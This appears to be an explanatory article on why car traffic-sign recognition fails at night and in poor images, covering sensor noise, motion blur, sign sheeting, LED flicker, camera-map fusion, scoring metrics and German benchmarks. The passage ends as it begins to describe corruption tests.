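# Traffic-sign recognition at night and in poor images: causes, evidence and vehicle safety

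## How a car reads a traffic sign

Traffic-sign recognition (TSR) is the task of finding a sign in a camera image and identifying it. In many cars, a camera behind the windscreen continuously films the road ahead, software picks out the signs, and the dashboard shows the current speed limit. If the car exceeds that limit, the system can sound a warning or hold the speed down. New cars in the European Union must have a version of this function, called intelligent speed assistance (ISA).

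Recognition gets worse when the image is poor, and carmakers warn owners about this. Kia's *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist* lists conditions including weak headlamps at night, sun glare, reflections from street lights or oncoming vehicles, and the sudden change of brightness at a tunnel entrance. Volvo, in *Road sign information*, also warns about worn signs. Researchers study a slightly longer list: darkness, glare, low sun, shadow, blur, noise (random variation in the pixel values), low resolution (too few pixels on the sign), image compression (which discards fine detail to save data) and worn signs. Deliberate tampering, such as sticking a pattern on a sign to fool the software, is a different problem because an attacker chooses how the software fails.

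It helps to follow a single sign through the system. Suppose a car approaches a 50 km/h sign on an unlit road.

### From the camera to a reading

The camera delivers a stream of still images, or frames. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (Martinez-Sanchez, Maquiling and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that reads temporary speed limits at road works and processes about 15 frames a second on a small computer in the car. At 50 km/h, a car travels a little under a metre between processed frames. The optics, headlamps and windscreen all affect how much of the sign's light the sensor captures. The prototype's camera sat inside the cabin, where the glass added glare and reflections to images that rain and low light had already blurred.

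The software then detects the sign, which means locating it in the full image and drawing a box around it. Wali, Abdullah and colleagues (2019), in *Vision-Based Traffic Sign Detection and Recognition Systems*, survey the older methods, which searched for the strong colours and simple shapes of road signs. Colour is unreliable at night because it changes with the light, the weather and the age of the sign, so Bargeton, Moutarde and colleagues (2010), in *Joint interpretation of on-board vision and static GPS cartography*, searched greyscale images for shapes alone. Most recent systems use neural networks, which learn what signs look like from large sets of labelled images.

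The network gives each box a confidence score, and the software discards boxes that score below a chosen threshold. It may also discard boxes because of their size. Schmidt, Abdul Nazar and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition*, tested their system in a driving simulator and dropped very small boxes so that it responded only to signs close enough to be relevant. The software can discard the dim 50 sign at this step, and the camera system then misses the sign unless a later frame yields a box that is kept.

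Classification means naming the sign inside a given box. The classifier picks one of the sign types it has learned or, as Wali and colleagues describe, rejects the box as a false detection. Small changes to a sign's design can therefore cause errors. When Sweden redrew the running children on a warning sign, the camera misread the sign as the road-works sign until engineers at the parts supplier Valeo loaded the new design, according to their head of development for this function in Auto.cz's *Jak funguje čtení značek v autě*.

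One network often detects and classifies signs in a single pass, but researchers still test the two steps separately. In a classification test, the software receives an image already cropped to the sign, so the results leave out signs that the detector would have missed.

A car reads the same sign many times as it approaches. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) tested software that combined the readings of successive frames by majority vote. The misclassification rate fell as the car got closer, with or without the vote, because the sign filled more pixels. Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues set a stricter rule, under which the software must track a sign for at least 15 frames in a row and at least 80% of the readings must agree. At 15 frames a second, this takes at least one second, during which a car at 50 km/h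 travels about 14 metres.

Voting across frames should help most against errors that differ from frame to frame, such as those from random noise. A shadow or a worn patch looks much the same in every frame, so a large majority of frames may give the same wrong answer.

Once the system accepts a reading, it may keep it for some time. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) describes tests in which researchers showed signs to commercial cars for one to three seconds, hid them for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the spot. The tests found that today's systems commonly store a detected sign until the car passes its position. A brief clear view at a distance can therefore be enough, but a brief misreading could also persist until the car reaches the sign.

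### Camera against map

Cars usually have another source of speed limits besides the camera. Many carry a digital map of limits and use satellite positioning to look up the road they are on. *Modular Traffic Sign Recognition applied to on-vehicle real-time visual detection* (2009) gave a reason for combining the two that has changed little since. The map can supply a limit when a lorry hides the sign, and the camera can supply a road-works limit that the map lacks. The two sources are not fully independent, because the map's limits may themselves come from sign recognition. Google fills in the limits on Google Maps partly by running AI over Street View and other images of signs, according to Jalopnik's *How Does Google Maps Know The Speed Limit*. Those images were taken earlier than the car's own, and probably in better light.

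When camera and map disagree, something has to settle it. Hana Stolařová, who leads this development work at Valeo, told Auto.cz that the carmaker decides whether the system should put more trust in the map or in the camera. Carmakers have decided differently:

- Mazda puts the camera first. In the manual that ManualsLib hosts as *When Driving*, the car shows the limit from the navigation system only if the camera has not recognised a sign.
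- Kia combines the two and falls back on the camera alone when navigation is unavailable, as Kia's *Intelligent Speed Limit Assist (ISLA)* explains.
- General Motors goes the other way: Chevrolet's *About Traffic Sign Recognition* tells owners that the feature needs navigation data to work at all.
- BMW's software compares signs that carry extra icons with data on board and then displays or ignores them, according to ManualsLib's *Driver assistance systems*.
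- Volvo tells owners only that the car "automatically prioritizes" one source or the other to suit the situation.

So the speed limit on the dashboard is weak evidence of what the camera read. On a motorway, the car can show the right limit even if something covers the sign on the slip road, because the car's position is enough to identify the type of road. But if the road authority lowered the limit on the unlit road from 70 to 50 last month, a car that favours an old map will still show 70, however clearly its camera reads the 50. Several of Auto.cz's staff had a similar problem on the Czech D3 motorway, where a new Fiat Panda and a new Audi Q7 ignored the 150 km/h limit because their data predated it. When the British research centre Thatcham tested a Tesla Model Y, the car struggled in the countryside. Thatcham's chief engineer for driver assistance told Auto Express, for *In-car speed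 limit warning tech fails to read road signs*, that this was partly due to weaker map data there.

The camera and the map sometimes both give the wrong speed limit. Bargeton and colleagues describe a car that has taken an exit lane with a limit of 50 while the main road beside it has a limit of 80. The camera correctly reads the 80 sign on the left, but that sign does not apply to the exit lane. A positioning error places the car on the main road, so the map also returns 80. No way of weighting the two results can produce 50. The team added a third input, a detector of lane changes, and a rule that a car in an exit lane accepts only decreasing limits.

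### From a reading to a warning

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) requires a car's intelligent speed assistance (ISA) system to display the speed limit and either warn the driver or control the speed. In the most common type of warning, a light flashes within 1.5 seconds of the car exceeding the limit. A sound or a pulse in the accelerator pedal follows after six seconds if the car is barely over the limit, or after three if it is 30% over. A speed-control system instead cuts engine power within 1.5 seconds, and the driver can override it by pressing the pedal harder.

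If the car shows too low a speed limit, the driver hears needless warnings, and if it shows too high a limit, the driver can exceed the real one without a warning. The error can also change the car's own speed if other functions use the limit. Auto.cz points out that a wrong limit affects adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and a distance from the car in front.

### Missed, misread or reported as unreadable

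Three outcomes are possible when recognition goes badly, and they call for different remedies.

When the system misses a sign, it does not detect the error, and the display keeps the previous limit or takes one from the map. Volvo warns that this can happen with signs that end a restriction, leaving the old symbol on the display after the car has passed the sign.

How much a misread sign matters depends on which signs the software confuses. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) contrasts two errors. In one, a classifier took a 20 speed-limit sign for a 70, which might make an automated car speed up. In the other, it took a school-crossing sign for a cycle-crossing sign, which would still alert a driver.

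Finally, the system may find a sign, be unable to read it reliably, and report that. This is the right response when the image does not contain enough information. The system can do this only if it has some evidence of a sign, either a box from the detector or a map entry that leads the software to expect one there.

Some cars already show the driver when they lack speed-limit information. Nissan has a symbol for "No speed limit information", and Tesla's *Intelligent Speed Assist* has one for a limit that the car only assumes. The European Commission requires a dedicated signal when no limit is available, and a question mark beside any assumed value, but only where signs are partly hidden, missing, badly placed or ambiguous, a list that does not include darkness. A separate rule requires a failure warning when something obscures the sensor, but it expressly excludes temporary causes such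 as sun glare. A carmaker could meet both rules with a system that gives no warning when it cannot read a sign in the dark.

Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues tested their prototype on about 35 minutes of driving footage that included 39 speed-limit signs. It never misread a sign, but it missed 18 of them, which the team attributes to unstable predictions in conditions such as night-time rain and heavy fog. The strict agreement rule probably explains both results, since it suppresses doubtful readings whether they are right or wrong. The system gave no output for those 18 signs, although a system could use unstable predictions to report an unreadable sign. The sample is small, and the team does not give separate figures for day and night.

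### How researchers keep score

Two ratios describe results like these. Precision is the share of the system's reports that are right, and recall is the share of real signs that it reports correctly:

precision = correct reports / all reports

recall = correct reports / all real signs

The prototype reported 22 signs, of which 21 were real, so its precision was 21/22, or 95.45%. It found 21 of the 39 real signs, a recall of 53.85%, so either figure alone would be misleading.

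Researchers who test classification usually report accuracy, the share of all test images that the classifier names correctly. High accuracy can hide failure on rare signs. If a test set has 980 images of a 50 sign and 20 of a 120 sign, a classifier that gets 975 of the first and 2 of the second right has an accuracy of 977/1,000, or 97.7%, yet it fails on nine out of ten 120 signs. Macro-averaged recall is the average of each sign class's recall, the share of its images named correctly, so rare classes count as much as common ones. In this example it is (99.5% + 10%) / 2, or about 55%.

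The same arithmetic applies to night images. If only 20 of the 1,000 images come from night drives, a classifier can fail on nearly all of them and still have an accuracy near 98%. Macro-averaging over sign classes does not solve this problem, because the night images may be spread thinly across every class. Detecting the failure requires a separate score for night images.

Detection is usually scored by mAP@50, or mean average precision at 50% overlap, which runs from 0 to 100%. A predicted box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least 50% of the total area the two cover. If a distant sign occupies 20 by 20 pixels, a predicted box of the same size that sits 5 pixels too far to the right shares 300 pixels with the true box, and together they cover 500, so the overlap is 60% and the detection counts. At 7 pixels the overlap drops to 48% and the detection does not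 count. On a sign 100 pixels wide, the same 7-pixel error would leave an overlap of 87%, so position errors lower the score much more for small, distant signs.

To score a detector, the evaluator sorts all its boxes for one sign class from most to least confident and works down the list. Recall rises as the boxes cover more of the real signs, but precision tends to fall as more of the boxes are false. Average precision is the average of precision over the whole range of recall, and mAP@50 is the mean of average precision over all sign classes. A car uses a single confidence threshold fixed by its makers, and at that threshold a detector with a high mAP@50 may still miss many dim signs.

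Schmidt and colleagues found that every detector they tried scored so close to the maximum on precision, recall and mAP@50 that they had to compare them on a stricter measure, which averages over overlap requirements from 50% to 95%. Even on that measure, a network with 9 million adjustable parameters scored 97.1% on signs and one with 57 million scored 97.4%. Their test images came from a set they had made by pasting five kinds of sign onto simulator backgrounds.

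## What optics and camera physics predict in poor light

Light from the 50 sign passes through the windscreen and the lens to the camera's sensor, a grid of pixels that convert photons (particles of light) into electrons. On an unlit road few photons arrive, and most ways of collecting more either blur the sign or wash it out. Rough estimates of each effect suggest that darkness alone destroys less information than one might expect, which matters when deciding whether better cameras or better training would help more.

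### Counting electrons

Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that collects 100 electrons on average might collect 93 in one frame and 108 in the next. This variation, called shot noise, follows a Poisson distribution, so its standard deviation is the square root of the mean. *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography* (2021) describes it as a limit that even a perfect sensor cannot avoid. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the signal divided by its random fluctuation. *Impact of Power Supply Noise on Image Sensor Performance in Automotive Applications* (2020) derives its maximum, which is the square root of the number of electrons.

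Real sensors add noise of their own. The model in *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (2026) has three further terms: read noise, which arises when the sensor converts charge to a voltage and reads it out; banding, a pattern of faint stripes; and quantization noise, from rounding the voltage to a digital level. Shot noise and read noise are enough for a rough estimate. Independent noise sources add as squares, so for N collected electrons and a read noise of r electrons:

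SNR = N / √(N + r²)

If the read noise is 3 electrons, the ratio falls as follows.

| Electrons collected | SNR with shot noise alone | SNR with read noise added |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.3 |

Night driving reaches the bottom of this table. Liu, Shah and Wandell (*ISETHDR*, 2025) simulated car cameras from the light in the scene to the finished image. They estimate that in large parts of a night scene a small pixel captures only a few dozen photons in a 16 ms exposure. The red, green or blue filter over each pixel of a colour camera rejects roughly two-thirds of the light, so thirty photons of white light yield about ten electrons.

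Amplification helps a little. According to *Towards Spatially-Varying Gain and Binning* (2025), most read noise enters after the amplifier, so raising the gain reduces its effect. If the later electronics add noise equivalent to 30 electrons at a gain of 1, the same noise is equivalent to 3 electrons at a gain of 10. But higher gain makes bright pixels reach their maximum value sooner.

The camera can also add neighbouring pixels together (binning). Four pixels with 10 electrons each make one with 40, and the SNR doubles from 2.3 to 4.6. But the sign is then half as many pixels wide, as if it were twice as far away.

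At a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.3, a single pixel is unreliable, but a digit covers many pixels. Suppose the white part of the sign gives 10 electrons per pixel and the black digits give 2. Software that called every pixel below 6 electrons black would get about 18% of the white pixels wrong. Telling a 50 from an 80, however, depends on the two strokes that an 8 has and a 5 lacks, which cover perhaps 20 pixels in all when the sign is 30 m away. Together those pixels give about 200 electrons, give or take 20, if they are white, and about 40, give or take 15, if they are black. An ideal classifier given the location of those pixels would almost never confuse a 50 with an 80. At one electron per white pixel, the totals would be 20 and 4, with a random variation of about 14, and the classifier would often be wrong.

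A few dozen photons per pixel are probably enough to read a speed limit if the image is sharp, no stray light scatters over it, and the software combines the right pixels.

### Size and smear

The sign's size in the image follows from similar triangles. If f is the focal length in pixels, W the sign's width and Z its distance, then:

width in pixels = f × W / Z

In a camera with a focal length of about 1,660 pixels, a 0.6 m sign 30 m away is about 33 pixels wide (1,660 × 0.6 / 30). *YOLO-LLTS* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar figure for distant signs, about 30 by 30 pixels in a 2,048 by 2,048 image, or 0.02% of its area. A digit's stroke is roughly a tenth of the sign's width, so at 30 m it is about 3 pixels wide.

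As the car approaches, the sign drifts towards the edge of the picture. A sign at lateral offset X from the camera's line of travel appears f × X / Z pixels from the centre. For a car travelling at speed v, that position changes at the rate:

image speed = f × X × v / Z²

At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with the sign 30 m ahead and 4 m to the side, the sign's image moves at 1,660 × 4 × 13.9 / 900, or about 100 pixels per second. A 30 ms exposure smears it by about 3 pixels, roughly the width of a digit's stroke. Halving the distance doubles the sign's width in the image but quadruples the smear.

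| Distance | Sign width | Stroke width | Smear in 30 ms | Smear in 10 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 17 pixels | 1.7 pixels | 0.8 pixels | 0.3 pixels |
| 30 m | 33 pixels | 3.3 pixels | 3.1 pixels | 1.0 pixel |
| 15 m | 66 pixels | 6.6 pixels | 12 pixels | 4.1 pixels |

With a 30 ms exposure, driving closer does not always make the sign easier to read. At 60 m the strokes are barely resolved, and at 15 m the smear is almost twice as wide as a stroke. The sign is clearest somewhere between those distances, but even there it is not very clear.

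A shorter exposure sharpens the image but collects less light. Cutting the exposure from 30 ms to 10 ms reduces the signal from 30 electrons to 10 and the SNR from 4.8 to 2.3. For the ideal reader described above, this is probably worthwhile, because that reader can average out noise across a stroke but cannot easily separate strokes that have blurred together.

Driving round a bend also blurs the image. On a curve with a radius of 100 m, a car at 50 km/h turns by about 8° per second, which shifts the whole image sideways at some 230 pixels per second, whatever the sign's distance. Over a 30 ms exposure, this produces about 7 pixels of smear, which can add to the smear from forward motion or partly cancel it.

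On motorways, a car's higher speed and a sign's greater distance to the side both make the sign move faster across the image. At 110 km/h, a sign 8 m to the side and 30 m ahead moves at about 450 pixels per second, four times as fast as in the first example. Kassing, Gibbons and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Sign Characteristics for Machine Vision Safety Benefits*, photographed American road signs from a moving car and found motion blur in their night images. They recommend cameras that combine a fast shutter with high sensitivity.

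### Headlights and sign sheeting

Most signs have no lamp and rely on retroreflection, which the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) defines as reflection that redirects incoming light back towards its source. White paint scatters light from headlights in all directions, so little of it returns to the car. Retroreflective sheeting contains tiny glass beads or prisms. A prism has three faces at right angles, and a ray that bounces off all three returns parallel to its original path.

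Engineers rate sheeting by its coefficient of retroreflection, which gives the sign's luminance (its brightness as seen from a particular direction) for each lux of light that falls on it:

luminance = coefficient × illuminance

If a car's headlights put 0.1 lux on a sign, new sheeting with a coefficient of 500 has a luminance of 50 candelas per square metre (cd/m²). American rules require white sheeting behind black text to keep a coefficient of at least 50, which gives 5 cd/m². Sheeting worn down to a coefficient of 10 gives 1 cd/m², about as dim as a dark road. The sign is then almost invisible to the camera, although it may look sound by day, when sunlight scatters off its surface. FHWA lists ultraviolet light, moisture and pollutants as the main causes of wear, and warns that daytime inspection is a poor way to find it. Kassing and colleagues add that signs below the minimum are not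 rare, even on some major roads.

A sign's brightness depends on the grade of its sheeting as well as its age. Under standard test conditions, the best white sheeting can be 11 times as bright as the basic grade. Dew and frost temporarily reduce retroreflection. Fog weakens the light on its way to the sign and again on its way back, so if 70% gets through in each direction, 49% completes the round trip.

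The camera also has to be close to the returning beam. This closeness is measured by the observation angle, between the line from the headlamp to the sign and the line from the sign to the observer. Hawkins (2021), in *Research on Traffic Sign Retroreflective Sheeting Performance*, calculates that for a driver and the left headlamp this angle grows from 0.27° at 500 feet (about 150 m) to 1.76° at 100 feet (about 30 m). A camera at the top of the windscreen, about 0.9 m from a headlamp, would have much the same angle at 30 m and twice that at 15 m. The standard laboratory angle is only 0.2°, so a sheet's official rating overstates how much light a camera receives from it at close range.

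As a result, for the common grades that Hawkins compares, luminance peaks at around 800 feet (240 m) and then declines as the car approaches. At 240 m, a 0.6 m sign is 4 pixels wide in the example camera, which is far too small to read. The sign then dims as its digits grow larger in the image.

### Too much light

A new sign can cause the opposite problem by saturating the image. Suppose each pixel collects 20 electrons during the exposure for each cd/m². The sign worn to the legal minimum gives 100 electrons and the new one gives 1,000. If a pixel can hold 10,000 electrons, both are well below the limit. But a camera set for a dark road also amplifies strongly, and at a gain of 16 the output reaches its maximum at 625 electrons, so every white pixel on the new sign has that maximum value. The digits may remain visible, but light from the white area spreads in the lens and narrows their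 strokes, and strokes 3 pixels wide can't narrow much before the digits become hard to read.

Human drivers have a similar problem. Hawkins cites a study in which drivers using high beams had to be closer to read text on the brightest sheeting than on a lower grade. *Shaded light*, an American trade article in Roads & Bridges, reports that researchers hoped to develop maximum brightness standards to complement the minimum ones.

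Glare from oncoming headlights does more damage because it spreads to parts of the image beyond the headlights. Lenses scatter light at the edge of the aperture and at dust and scratches, and some light bounces between the glass surfaces. According to Liu and colleagues, reflections between any pair of surfaces typically carry less than one ten-thousandth of the light. But headlights can be 100,000 times as bright as the dark areas beside them, so a reflection carrying one ten-thousandth of their light would still be ten times as bright as those areas.

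Stray light of this kind, called flare, adds brightness across the image of the sign. If the white area gives 100 electrons per pixel and the digits 10, the difference of 90 is about eight times the noise. If flare adds 1,000 electrons to every pixel, the difference is still 90, but the extra photons bring their own shot noise, so the difference is only about twice the noise. Software can subtract flare's average brightness but not this random noise.

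A longer exposure does not always help near a headlight. Liu and colleagues photographed and simulated a road scene at exposures from 5 to 40 ms. Cyclists became easier to see as the exposure increased, but at the longest exposure, flare from the headlights behind them spread and hid much of them. A sign just beside an oncoming car's headlights should be obscured in the same way. The windscreen adds two more surfaces that can reflect or scatter light, as can any dirt on them.

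When the sun is low and ahead of the car, the lens flares, the face of the sign is in shadow, and the camera shortens its exposure to cope with the bright sky. If the exposure is ten times shorter, a shaded sign that would have given 100 electrons gives 10, so its SNR is roughly what it would be at night. When the sun is low and behind the car, the sign's plastic surface can reflect sunlight into the lens like a mirror. Installers often turn signs slightly away from square to the road to reduce this glare.

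Carmakers usually handle strong contrast with high dynamic range (HDR) imaging, which combines long and short exposures to keep detail in both dark and bright areas. Many automotive sensors take the exposures one after another, and *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that this can distort fast-moving objects. In the example above, a sign at 15 m moves 4 pixels in 10 ms, so combining two exposures taken 10 ms apart would show the digits twice, 4 pixels apart.

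Split-pixel sensors avoid the delay by putting a large and a small light detector in each pixel and exposing both at the same time. Liu and colleagues simulated one whose small detector was 100 times less sensitive than the large one, but did not test it on signs. The combined image revealed a motorcyclist whom flare had hidden. Across all 2,000 simulated scenes, however, average precision for cars stayed at 0.39, and for people it rose only from 0.224 to 0.244, which the team does not consider significant. They conclude that averages can hide gains in a few important scenes. An object detector trained on ordinary photographs may also have been unable to make full use of the better images.

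### LED signs that go dark

Electronic signs make their own light, so their brightness doesn't depend on headlights or sheeting. Their weakness is that the light is usually not continuous. Most light-emitting diodes (LEDs) are dimmed by pulse-width modulation, which switches them on and off so fast that people see a steady glow. The share of time they are on sets their apparent brightness. Wittpahl, Deegan and colleagues (2021) explain in *An analytic-numerical image flicker study to test novel flicker metrics* that designers have to stay above 90 cycles a second to hide the flicker from human eyes, but can otherwise choose the frequency and pulse length.

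At 90 cycles a second, each cycle lasts 11.1 ms. An LED dimmed to 10% is on for 1.1 ms of it. A camera with a 2 ms exposure records some of that light only if the exposure begins during the pulse or less than 2 ms before it, which is a window of 3.1 ms. For the other 8 ms of the cycle the exposure falls entirely in the dark:

share of dark frames = 1 − (pulse length + exposure) / cycle length = 1 − (1.1 + 2) / 11.1 ≈ 72%

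An exposure of 10 ms or more always catches some light from a pulsed LED sign, and one of 30 ms, typical of a dark road, covers two to three pulses. A camera can therefore have more trouble with LED signs in bright daylight, when its exposures are short, than at night, when they are long.

Signs are brighter by day, and brighter signs use longer pulses. If each LED were on for 50% of the cycle, the share of dark frames in this example would fall to 32%. But some displays are multiplexed, meaning that they light their rows or columns in turn, so each LED is on for only a small part of the cycle even at full brightness. A multiplexed sign in strong sunshine comes closest to the 72%.

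The calculation treats the sign as one point, but most cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes the image row by row. Sumner (2020), in *Describing and Sampling the LED Flicker Signal*, uses an example with 40 microseconds between rows. At that rate, the 33 rows of a sign at 30 m start their exposures over a span of 1.3 ms. The sign would then be wholly dark in about 60% of frames, and in another 24% only some of its rows would record the pulse. Such a frame could show only the top half of an 8. *VDFP* (2026), which studies the stripes this effect causes in videos of LED screens, also finds that shorter exposures typically make them worse.

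Voting across frames may not help, because a camera taking 30 frames a second captures a sign flickering at 90 cycles a second at the same point in its cycle every time. A sign that is dark in one frame is then dark in all of them. If the frames were independent, the chance of ten dark frames in a row would be 0.72 to the tenth power, or about 4%. At 90.5 cycles a second, the timing drifts through a full cycle in two seconds, so the sign stays dark for about 1.4 seconds at a stretch, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 20 m. These gaps do more harm when the system requires more consecutive frames to agree.

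Electronic signs can avoid this problem by pulsing faster. *Guidance and Readability Criteria for Traffic Sign Recognition Systems* (Chidambara Raj, Sozio and van der Velden, 2020), a report for Austroads, the association of Australian and New Zealand road agencies, followed trials in which some cars had struggled with electronic signs. The Australian standard for electronic speed signs requires at least 2,500 pulses a second, so a 2 ms exposure spans five cycles and no frame is dark. The standard for general message boards requires only 100 pulses a second, but road crews sometimes use portable message boards as speed signs at road works, where a car usually has to rely on its camera alone.

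Camera makers can also lengthen the exposure to at least one full pulse cycle, or about 11 ms. Wittpahl and colleagues simulated 24 combinations of pulse and exposure and found that a light was distinguishable from its background more often at 11 ms than at 5 ms. Their model was deliberately simple and not based on a real sensor. In daylight, an 11 ms exposure would saturate an ordinary pixel, so the sensor needs a way to handle the excess light. Chidambara Raj and colleagues list three designs: extra capacitors that store the overflow, added components that filter the signal (called chopping), and split pixels. A split pixel can use a long exposure for its small detector and a short one for its large detector.

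Long exposures increase motion blur. At 15 m, an 11 ms exposure smears the example sign by 4.5 pixels, compared with 0.8 pixels for a 2 ms exposure. Jamdar (2026), in *ISET-LFM*, describes this trade-off between flicker and motion blur as fundamental to split-pixel designs, and has released simulated driving scenes for training software to remove flicker. Another approach aligns and merges three successive frames, which only works if at least one frame captured the light.

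### What image processing adds

A camera's raw output is a mosaic of red, green and blue readings. Processing turns it into a picture, and each step that makes the picture look better can also change how the sign appears in it.

Denoising averages neighbouring pixels in some form. A plain average over 5 by 5 pixels cuts independent noise to a fifth, but it also mixes a black stroke 3 pixels wide with the white on either side, so that even the middle of the stroke keeps only 60% of its contrast. Better denoisers try to average along edges rather than across them, and learned ones fill in detail based on what images usually look like. Both can produce a sharp edge in the wrong place when the signal is weak relative to the noise. The remaining noise is correlated between neighbouring pixels and forms blotches that can be as wide as a stroke.

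White balance corrects for the colour of the light by multiplying the red, green and blue channels by different amounts. An orange street lamp gives off little blue light, so the processor may multiply the blue channel by a large factor, which also amplifies its noise.

Tone mapping compresses the scene's range of brightness into the 256 levels of an ordinary image. If the brightest headlight is 100,000 times as bright as the road and the scale is linear, anything less than about 200 times as bright as the road rounds to zero, including the sign. A logarithmic scale keeps the sign because it gives each factor of ten in brightness about 51 levels. But if the sign's white background is five times as bright as its digits, the two are only 36 levels apart, compared with perhaps 200 in a clear daytime image. Stretching the contrast afterwards does not recover what noise has hidden, because it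 amplifies the noise too. Multiplying a signal of 10 with noise of 4.4 by ten gives a signal of 100 with noise of 44. Lin and colleagues make the same objection to brightening dark images before detection.

Compression divides the image into small blocks, often 8 by 8 pixels, and stores fine detail less exactly than broad shapes. The 33-pixel sign is about four blocks across, and its digits are fine detail. Noise makes the loss of detail worse because it uses up storage that would otherwise go to real edges. Many cars pass the camera's output to the processor with little or no compression of this kind, so compression probably matters more for stored video and images that researchers collect from the internet.

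### Why a network trained on clean images fails

An ideal reader could tell a 50 from an 80 at ten electrons per pixel. A network trained on daytime images falls short of this because it learned to recognise signs from images that looked different. This difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on is called distribution shift. According to Lin and colleagues, two widely used sign datasets, the German GTSRB and the Chinese TT100K, lack night-time scenes, so a network trained on either has had little chance to learn what signs look like in the dark.

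Dark images weaken a network's response to edges because networks usually rescale their input with an average and a spread fixed during training. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and a training spread of 0.25, white at 0.9 and black at 0.1 in a clear image end up 3.2 units apart. In a dark image, white at 0.09 and black at 0.01 end up 0.32 units apart. White is nine times as bright as black in both images, but the filters that respond to edges respond a tenth as strongly in the dark one. Many networks rescale again between layers with other stored averages, so the mismatch carries on into the later layers. Noise, by contrast, sets off edge filters in areas that should be flat.

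Colour fails earlier than shape. The red rim of a speed-limit sign is one of the easiest cues in daylight. Suppose that in poor light a pixel on the rim gives 10 electrons behind a red filter and 5 behind a green one. The difference is 5 electrons, but shot noise and a read noise of 3 electrons per pixel give that difference a random variation of about 5.7. One pair of pixels therefore cannot establish that the rim is red. Averaging along the whole rim would, but training on clean images does not require a network to average so widely.

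A poor image does not necessarily lower the network's confidence. A typical classifier gives each sign type a score and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. Scores of 4 for a 50 sign, 1 for an 80 and 0 for a 30 become 94%, 5% and 2%, after rounding. Scores of −1, −4 and −5 give the same percentages, because only the differences between scores matter. If weak evidence lowers every score, the top-scoring sign's probability can therefore stay high, and a classifier that cannot reject the image will still report that sign.

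Deep darkness probably causes mostly missed signs, because weak edges should lower the detector's confidence. Smear is more likely to cause misreadings, because it blurs the digits but leaves a bright disc that is easy to find. Physics alone does not determine which error will occur.

Lost information and distribution shift also need different remedies. Retraining on night images can correct a shift, but no software can read an LED sign from a frame in which its LEDs were off. The arithmetic suggests that shift is the larger problem for noise at ten electrons, and that lost information is the larger problem for long smears, clipped signs and heavy flare.

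### Predictions that tests can check

These estimates rest on idealised cameras and round numbers, so their value lies in the patterns they predict.

- Retraining on dark and noisy images should recover much of the accuracy that a network loses to darkness and noise. It should recover much less of what the network loses to long smears, and nothing from unlit signs.
- Scaling down the pixel values of a clean image does not reproduce a night image, because the SNR stays the same. Networks should therefore cope better with artificial darkening than with real night images of the same brightness, unless the test also adds noise.
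- Real night images could also be easier in one respect. A good retroreflective sign stands out against a black background, so detection may hold up better than classification on well-kept roads.
- Night should cost more accuracy on small signs than on large ones, since a small sign offers fewer pixels over which to average the noise.
- By day, errors should keep falling as the car approaches. At night, with long exposures, they should level off or rise again over the last few tens of metres, particularly at high speed.
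- The condition of a sign's sheeting should matter a great deal at night and very little by day.
- Failures on LED signs should depend on the refresh rate more than on darkness. The same car might read one manufacturer's sign every time and miss another's in full daylight, and its misses should come in long runs of consecutive frames.

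## Experiments with artificially degraded sign images

To test predictions like these, researchers need images that differ in only one condition. They can rarely get such images on real roads, so many teams make them by degrading clear daytime pictures in software. This method became attractive once classifiers made almost no errors on the clear pictures.

### Two German benchmarks and their ceiling

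The best-known test of classification is the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB). Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues made it from about ten hours of video that they filmed from a car in 2010, entirely by day (*Man vs. Computer*, 2012). They cut out the signs and kept 30 images of each physical sign, taken as the car approached, which gave 51,840 images in 43 classes. They put all 30 images of a sign in the same half of the data, training or test, so that a classifier could not do well on the test by remembering particular signs.

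The team also had 32 volunteers each classify about 400 of the 12,630 test images. They saw an enlarged copy and a contrast-enhanced copy beside each original, and averaged 98.84% accuracy. The best of eight candidates then classified the whole test set over several sessions and scored 99.22%. A committee of neural networks scored 99.46%. The highest score on GTSRB's *Results* page is 99.71%, or about 37 errors.

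The committee's errors came mostly from poor images. More than 15% of them involved a single priority-road sign, in frames so overexposed that its yellow centre had almost vanished. Over 70% of the best person's errors involved speed-limit signs, mainly in small images where the digits ran together.

By day, errors should keep falling as the car gets closer, because the sign appears larger. People's errors did fall this way, and the best performers made none on signs larger than 45 pixels. The algorithms' error rates rose slightly again on the largest images, many of which were blurred or showed a slightly displaced double of the sign. There were few images of that size, so one or two badly photographed signs could explain much of the rise.

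The companion test for detection, the German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark (GTSDB), consists of 900 full road scenes with 1,206 signs, photographed in daytime and at dusk. *Detection of Traffic Signs in Real-World Images* (Houben, Stallkamp and colleagues, 2013) reports the results of a competition scored by the area under the precision-recall curve. Three of the 18 teams scored 100% on prohibitory signs, one of them also scored 100% on danger signs, and another scored 100% on mandatory signs. The best team overall needed several seconds per image, which is far too slow for use in a car.

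Scores this high made it hard to tell good systems apart, and neither benchmark included night images. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026), which introduces a much larger sign dataset, warns that high benchmark accuracy does not necessarily mean robust recognition on real roads.

### How a corruption test works

An image corruption is an artificial degradation, such as darkening, blur, noise, dirt, haze or compression, that software applies to a clean image. Testers apply each corruption at several strengths, usually five, and plot the classifier's accuracy against severity. The correct labels stay the same, so testers don't have to relabel the images.

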